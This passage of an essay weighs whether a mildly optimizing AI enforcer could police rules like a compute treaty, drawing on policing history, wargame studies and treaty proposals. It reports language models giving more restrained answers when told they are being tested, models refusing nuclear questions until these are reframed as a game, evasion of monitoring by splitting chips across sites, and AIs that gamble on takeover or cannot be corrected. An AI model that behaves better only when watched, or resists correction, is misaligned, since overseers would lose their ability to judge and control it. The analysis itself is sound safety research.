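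### Models that behave better under test

A model may also show more restraint when it has reason to think it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to start a war. The 32 scenarios varied the chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Half of the 12,800 prompts began with an extra sentence telling the model that this was a test of its alignment with human values.

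The average answer was 20.7 without that sentence and 7.3 with it. All 20 models gave lower answers when it was included, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 26.8 to almost zero. The chance of success was the most influential factor for 17 of the models without the sentence, while civilian deaths were the most influential for 12 with it. This was mostly because the models gave less weight to the reasons for going to war, not clearly because they gave more to civilian deaths. Chupilkin doesn't conclude that the models were deceiving anyone, but a developer who tests an enforcer openly could easily overestimate how restrained it will be once deployed.

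Framing can also have the opposite effect. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer direct questions about launching a nuclear attack, but all nine in the study engaged once the question became a move in a board game. The designers had also made launching the winning move, so the game gave the models no reason for restraint beyond any they already had. Jensen and colleagues report that some of the models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, although the strategic facts were identical.

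Most of these studies measure escalation between states, which is quite different from enforcing a few rules against smugglers or gangs. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) is more relevant because it adapts the design of Rivera and colleagues to measure legal risk and moral harm. A test for an enforcer would also need opponents who break rules in small steps, hide among civilians and learn from each response. It would need to record how many violations the system stopped as well as how much force it used.

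Even a game with those features would leave a problem that Matlin (2026), in *Position*, raises about open-ended wargames. A language model often acts as both referee and player, so its text determines both what a side attempts and what happens as a result. An enforcer could look effective because the referee credited its actions with too much success. Matlin accepts such games as stress tests, which can expose failures, but not as proof that a system is safe to use. GPT-5.2's games with deadlines exposed such a failure, which had not appeared in its 40 quiet turns against its own copy.

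## Which lessons carry over to a mildly optimizing AI enforcer

Wargames can show how a language model behaves under pressure, but most leave out the informers, recruits and reserves that helped or hurt restrained forces in the field. The best evidence about these factors still comes from people, and it applies to an AI enforcer only where a method would work for the same reason it worked for police or soldiers. New York's officers could stop shooting at fleeing burglars partly because detectives could look for the burglars later. An AI enforcer that copied this restraint but had no way to trace people would probably get worse results.

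### Proposals for AI enforcement

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known argument for machine-assisted policing in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines that somebody discovers an easy way to destroy a city with common materials. Threats of punishment would stop most people from using it, but Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" who would go ahead whatever happened to them. States would then have to intercept these people while they were still preparing.

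Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and passes suspicious footage to a human officer. The officer can ask for an explanation, then send an inspector, a police unit or a drone, and may order an arrest if the wearer ignores repeated warnings. At about $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of world GDP. He doesn't say whether states should build it, and concedes that it could protect despots from rebellion. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world vulnerable in the way Bostrom describes and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

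MIRI, where Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, has drafted a treaty against superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), countries would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth roughly $500,000 in 2025) into monitored buildings. A country could attack a secret project only in an emergency or after exhausting the alternatives, and would have to minimise collateral harm and stop attacking once the project stopped. These conditions closely resemble necessity and minimum force. In this draft, people and states enforce the treaty, though AI could help them monitor the chips.

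Other proposals would put the limits inside AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes agents that refuse illegal orders and won't use illegal means to carry out legal ones. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) extends the idea to states, whose agents would refuse to break a chosen treaty. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds outside software that can narrow what a misbehaving agent may do in its next interaction, and can then revoke its authority or decommission it.

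*Freeing Thucydides*, a self-described speculative blog post, makes the most far-reaching proposal. It suggests that two rival states could hand their weapons to an AI system that both trust to follow a fixed set of rules. Rival states fight partly because neither can disarm and trust the other to keep its promises.

These proposals concern what an enforcer may do and who controls it. Mild optimization would be a further choice about how hard the enforcer searches for plans.

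### The mechanisms compared

Every verdict in this table is an inference from human cases, since no experiment has tested a mildly optimizing enforcer against opponents who adapt.

| Mechanism in human forces | Condition that makes it work | Would an AI enforcer meet the condition? | Does the lesson carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty replaces severity | Violators expect to be caught and care about a modest penalty | Yes, if it can observe the violation and the violators have something to lose | Probably |
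| Obstacles replace force | The violation needs something scarce that guards can control | Yes for advanced chips, much less for software | Probably |
| Opponents probe predictable limits | They can watch many responses and learn from them | Yes, perhaps more than human forces | Probably |
| A reserve backs up a restrained front line | It is strong enough, arrives in time, and its holder will use it | Only if people build one and agree who commands it | Probably |
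| Narrow demands win compliance | Violators can obey and keep most of what they want | Yes for most firms, no for a project devoted to the banned goal | In part |
| Restraint brings tips | Bystanders know something and can safely report it | Often in a town, seldom in a secret project | In part |
| Restraint avoids revenge | Harm creates new opponents | Yes among people, but probably not among AI systems | In part |
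| Restraint costs soldiers dearly | They feel fear, fatigue and anger | No | No |
| Restrained forces can win | For this to support mild optimization, they must have limited their planning too | No, they limited only their actions | No |

### Certainty, persistence and obstacles

Offenders respond more to the chance of capture than to the length of the sentence, and an AI enforcer could easily raise that chance because it can check the thousandth car as carefully as the first. It also doesn't need a brilliant plan if it can keep looking. Suppose a banned training run takes 100 days and the enforcer has a 5% chance of noticing it on any given day. The chance that the run goes unnoticed for all 100 days is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

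If a better algorithm shortens the run to ten days, the enforcer catches it only 40% of the time. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the published version of the MIRI draft, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues believe that their agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but warn that advances in AI could make it less effective. The draft therefore restricts some research as well as training.

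The calculation also assumes that each day brings a new chance of detection. If the chips are in a basement that no sensor covers, more days of monitoring will not help the enforcer find them. It would do better to combine different kinds of evidence, such as electricity use, purchase records and the movements of skilled staff, because a project hidden from one may show up in another.

The certainty of punishment deters only those who care about the penalty. An AI company that could lose its chips and its legal business has good reason to obey. A group that expects superintelligence to give it control of the world may value success so highly that no lawful penalty would deter it, and then the enforcer has to rely on denial or incapacitation.

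How well denial works depends largely on what the violation requires. In Bostrom's hypothetical, anyone can build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and no state could lock all of those away. Advanced AI chips are far easier to control because Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. Once the chips are in guarded buildings, much of the remaining work is routine, such as comparing logs and counting hardware. Many ordinary plans would do this work well, so a quantilizer would lose little by ignoring unusual ones.

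### Limits that opponents can predict

Taliban gunmen learned how long air support took by watching it arrive. Opponents could probably learn an AI enforcer's habits faster. If the same system guards 100 gates, a trick that works at one will probably work at the other 99, whereas 100 human guards differ in what they notice. A violator who steals a copy of the system could also test thousands of tricks on it in private, and the deployed enforcer would encounter only the one that worked.

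A quantilizer chooses at random only among the best-scoring fraction of plans, so its responses will vary little if those plans are nearly alike. To add variation, designers could randomise the timing and depth of inspections, as peacekeepers can.

Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), which argues for a treaty like MIRI's, defends predictability, describing lawful force as "meant to be predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided." A company can't obey a limit that it doesn't know. The enforcer can reconcile predictability with unpredictable checks by publishing what it forbids and what will happen to violators, but not when or how it will check.

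A published threshold is still open to salami tactics. Under a limit of 16 chips, a violator could put 15 in each of many buildings. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, one such site would need more than five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but 100 sites working together without loss of efficiency could do it in 19 days. An enforcer that judged each building separately would find no violation. MIRI's draft would restrict research on methods for spreading training across many sites, and it would track chip sales.

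### Who holds the reserve?

A mild enforcer will sometimes run out of good plans, as the Dutch battalion at Srebrenica ran out of options, and someone must then be ready to use stronger measures. Suppose the enforcer stops 95% of attempts and passes the rest to human officers, who stop 80% of those, for a combined 99%. The officers get only the hardest cases, though, and often have little time to deal with them.

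In MIRI's draft, the reserve belongs to states. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, must unanimously approve short-notice inspections, so either country could presumably block an inspection of itself. A country also has five days to answer an inquiry, which is long enough to move a hard drive. But the draft lets a country with credible evidence act without waiting for the council, which reviews any cyber or military attack afterwards. Britain's intervention in Sierra Leone suggests that this provision can work, since Britain sent troops within days on its own authority. The provision also leaves each country to judge whether it faces an emergency, and a nuclear power might judge wrongly.

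Designers might prefer to hold a more powerful AI in reserve and switch it on when the mild one fails. This could undo most of the protection that mild optimization gives. Take a quantilizer whose ceiling on hidden harm is 10 times the human officers' level in 95% of cases, and suppose that designers loosen it to 10,000 times for the hardest 5%. If the officers' plans are equally harmful in both groups, the average ceiling is

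0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 10,000 ≈ 510.

Nearly all of it comes from the rare cases. An opponent who wanted to discredit the enforcer could also fake hard cases to trigger the use of the stronger system, much as insurgents provoke soldiers into using heavy weapons.

The AI in *Freeing Thucydides* would hold the weapons itself, so the same system would be both the front line and the reserve, and nobody would be left to step in if it failed or went wrong.

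### Tips, revenge and bargains

The evidence from Iraq and Afghanistan applies fairly directly to an enforcer that guards a town or a camp, because it works among people who see things and talk to one another. If it harms innocent residents, they will probably tell it less, and some may help the smugglers.

A secret AI project has few bystanders. Most people who know about it work for it, but their information is far more useful than a typical tip. MIRI's draft would give them confidential channels and legal protection. The wartime model of informing suggests that restraint should matter here too, though mainly through its effect on these insiders. An engineer with doubts about her employer may be more willing to call an inspector if she expects the authorities to seize the computers than if she expects them to bomb the building with her friends inside.

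If the violators are AI systems running without human help, there may be no bystanders. There is also no sign that shutting down one copy of a program would lead others to seek revenge, though the people or the country that owned it might. Minimum force restricts an enforcer much less when its target is software. Proportionality allows a quicker response against a program than against a driver, because suspending the program on thin evidence may lose somebody a day's work, whereas shooting the driver may kill an innocent person.

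A narrow demand works only if violators trust the enforcer to go easier on them when they comply, and Rio's gangs lost that trust when the raids resumed. *Freeing Thucydides* argues that an AI could plausibly guarantee to follow specific rules indefinitely, which no human institution can do. If so, an AI enforcer could offer a more credible bargain than Rio's police did. But people who can retrain the enforcer can make it break its promises, so violators would have to trust those people too. The post also concedes that inspecting a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, isn't enough to tell what the model will do.

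The bargain must leave potential violators something to lose. MIRI's draft permits AI for medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation, so most companies could obey it and stay in business. Developers who want only superintelligence have no such reason to comply.

### Without fear or anger

At a checkpoint, every second of restraint increases the danger to the soldiers. A machine can let a car come closer because a destroyed machine can be replaced. It also doesn't get angry when people throw bricks at it. Using minimum force should therefore be easier for an AI enforcer than for a platoon, although the people queuing behind the machine still need protection.

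Time pressure may weaken a model's restraint, as fear weakens a soldier's. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in Payne's open-ended wargames but not in those with deadlines.

Fear also keeps officials within the law. O'Keefe et al. use the term "AI henchmen" for agents that are loyal to their principals and obey the law only to keep them out of trouble. A policeman who receives an illegal order may refuse because he could go to prison, or because it disgusts him. A would-be dictator needs thousands of such people to cooperate, but would no longer need them if he had a force of AI henchmen.

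Similarly, an AI enforcer wouldn't worry about a court martial, as many UN peacekeepers did when they stayed in their bases. But its developers could accidentally give it the same bias towards inaction. If they penalise it for every wrongful intervention, which they can see, but seldom learn of the violations it missed, they will train it to do nothing in doubtful cases.

### Why successful restraint doesn't support weak search

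New York's police limited their actions, firing fewer bullets, but did not limit their planning. Their success therefore doesn't show that an AI enforcer could manage with less optimization.

If anything, the human record suggests that it would be harder for a system that searches only mildly to succeed with little force. Several of the best results under restraint came from using unusual plans in place of violence, such as Boston's threat to punish a whole gang for one shooting and Rio's decision to announce its occupations in advance.

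Designers could avoid part of this problem by doing the difficult planning themselves. Once people had devised Boston's strategy, officers could carry it out with ordinary police work. Similarly, designers could add good strategies to the set of plans from which a quantilizer chooses, and update the set when opponents adapt. The skill and speed of the human planners would then limit the search for new plans.

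An experiment could separate the effects of a minimum-force rule from those of mild optimization. Researchers could run the same enforcement game against opponents who learn, with both limits, either one alone, or neither. If the enforcer did well under the rule alone but badly under mild optimization alone, the analogy with restrained police would be misleading.

### How many failures can an enforcer afford?

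Police often fail to solve crimes. American police solved about 66.5% of murders in 2025, up from around 50% in 2021 and 2022, according to *Murders in 2025 Were Likely Solved at the Highest Rate This Century*. German police solve more than 90%, by the figures in NewsNation's *Nearly half of all US murders go unsolved, data shows*. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) reports that American police cleared 47.4% of violent crimes and 17.4% of property crimes, mostly by arrest.

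A third of American murderers escape arrest, yet the murder rate in 2025, at 4.1 per 100,000 people, equalled the lowest since the FBI's estimates began in 1936. A society can evidently be fairly safe despite that many failures. The low murder rate may also have helped police solve more cases by giving detectives more time for each. Every murder in these figures had already happened, and police can tolerate such failures because each one, however terrible for the victims, leaves society able to try again.

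A ban on a technology that could kill millions may not allow a second try. If an enforcer stops each attempt with probability *r*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − *r*ⁿ.

With 100 attempts and 99% interception, that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Share of attempts stopped | At least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
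|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Cutting the number of attempts to a tenth helps about as much as cutting the failure rate to a tenth, so deterrence is valuable even when it can't stop the most committed violators. But deterrence has a limit in Bostrom's example, where one person in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. If each of them tried once, an enforcer that stopped 99.99% of attempts would still have a 55% chance of missing at least one.

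Real attempts aren't independent, and those against an AI enforcer may be strongly correlated. Suppose there is a 1% chance that every copy of the system shares a flaw that lets any attempt through, and that otherwise the system never fails. It still stops 99% of attempts on average, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is only 1%, not 63%, though if one succeeds, all 100 do. If violators can search for such a flaw and tell one another about it, the chance of failure will soon rise above 1%.

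High reliability also tends to produce false alarms. If one person in a million is plotting and the software wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, officers will have to investigate about 10,000 innocent people for each plotter. Bostrom suggests that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Achieving even that ratio would require software that wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000. El Salvador's president admitted to a far lower ratio, but gang members are much more common than people who want to destroy cities.

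Designers can make a missed violation less likely to be catastrophic by setting the limit well below the dangerous level. MIRI's draft forbids training above 10²⁴ operations. By 2025, developers had already trained about 30 models with more than ten times that much, and none of them caused a catastrophe. A single hidden run just above the limit would therefore probably not end the world, and the violator would have to take several more steps to become that dangerous. An enforcer no better than American homicide detectives would have a 66.5% chance of noticing each step. If those chances were independent, it would catch a violator who needed five steps 99.6% of the time. Better algorithms shrink this margin because they let a violator do more with the same number of operations.

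### Review before and after the act

A court can take years to decide whether the force a police officer used in two seconds was excessive. Because the court rules only after the officer has acted, the law relies on the prospect of that judgment to influence him.

This method depends on having someone to punish. O'Keefe et al. describe an imaginary prison whose warden withholds a prisoner's medicine until the prisoner goes blind. The prisoner could sue a human warden but not an AI agent, because the statute covers only persons, and in a state with strong immunity he may have no one else to sue. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that scholars at the workshop disagreed about whether lawsuits could control companies' AI agents, but few disputed that lawsuits would restrain a government's AI agents less than its human ones.

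Developers therefore have to build in most of the limits beforehand, so they must decide how an enforcer should treat situations nobody has seen yet. Courts avoid that task by using words like "reasonable" and deciding what they mean case by case. Maas and Olasunkanmi would have an agent reason about its treaty obligations before each action. *Mind The Gap* (2026) objects that a language model doesn't weigh legal risk as a human judge does, because it only predicts the next piece of text. That objection isn't decisive, since a system could reach sound judgments differently from a judge, and researchers can test whether it does.

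A harder problem is that the law assumes human limits. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when people take them but damaging at the speed and scale of AI. For example, it is ordinary police work for an officer to stop a driver and ask where she is going. If an AI enforcer asked every driver that question every day, each stop might be lawful, but no legislature would have approved questioning on that scale.

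The workshop participants also worried that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits, and that it can give force to rules legislators never expected anyone to apply strictly. For minor offences, an enforcer that settles for "good enough" may be better than one that catches everybody. The case for near-perfect enforcement is strong only where a single violation could be catastrophic.

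Reviewing force after it is used is still useful, and the findings could be easier to put into practice with an AI enforcer than with people. Philadelphia's police ignored a rule on shooting because their mayor did not want it followed. If an inquiry finds that an AI enforcer was too rough with crowds, its developers can change every copy within days and test whether the change worked.

Review can't undo a death, however, so its timing should depend on whether people can reverse the action. An enforcer could suspend a training run or lock a cluster of chips on its own authority, with human review afterward, but it would need a human decision before doing anything that could kill. MIRI's draft has elements of this arrangement. Its technical body can pause a training run that alarms it, and its director can change key thresholds in an emergency for up to 30 days without the council's approval.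 The arrangement is weakest against a fast attack that only deadly force would stop, because approval may come too late, as it did at Srebrenica.

### Would a mild enforcer be enough?

People who think a mild enforcer would be enough can point out that it doesn't have to outthink its opponents in general, because its task is narrow. With a few clear rules, control of scarce chips and weeks in which to notice a violation, it could succeed with ordinary plans, and human officers would handle what it missed. *Freeing Thucydides* suggests that very large numbers of trustworthy AI systems, no more intelligent than people, might be able to hold power between rival states, and notes that anything large is hard to conceal.

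The opponents may also be weaker than the worst case. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* argues that an AI system expecting its developers to replace it might gamble on a takeover with little chance of success, or might misjudge its own strength. An enforcer could face several clumsy attempts, which people could learn from, before a competent one.

Above all, supporters can argue that the alternative is worse, because an enforcer that searches without limit for the best plan might stop more violators but cause a catastrophe itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that violators have a 10% chance of beating a mild enforcer and a 1% chance of beating a maximizer. If the mild enforcer's own chance of causing a comparable disaster is negligible, it is the safer choice when the maximizer's chance, which nobody knows, is more than 9%.

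The case against starts from the fact that defenders must protect everything while attackers need to succeed only once. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argues that even powerful, well-meaning artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems that can do most of what people can, would often fail to stop dangerous ones. He gives three reasons: attack is easier than defence, people wouldn't trust the good systems enough, and resources would be short. In a passage that Max Ra quotes on the AI Alignment Forum, Byrnes adds that a system outside human control can steal, lie and start wars, and doesn't have to coordinate among people who disagree.

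Mild optimization would give the enforcer another handicap, because a violator who searches as hard as possible will look for gaps that only an unusual plan would close. Human backup may come too late. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* raises the concern that even people with obedient AGIs could lose to others who order theirs to attack first.

Both arguments are plausible, but they fit different stages of a violation. The optimistic one is stronger while violators are still trying to build a dangerous system, which takes time and requires chips and electricity that the enforcer can monitor. They resemble a gang that must bring its guns past a checkpoint. Once violators have a powerful system running and can use it to plan, the pessimistic argument is stronger. They then resemble M23, which had the backing of Rwanda's army and was too strong for the peacekeepers at Goma.

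Byrnes's list of measures that might work includes forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI. A mild enforcer looks most promising for this task, because it would act before the opponent gains an advantage in planning. The list also includes friendly AGIs that people can't correct or switch off, which would leave no humans in reserve to overrule them.
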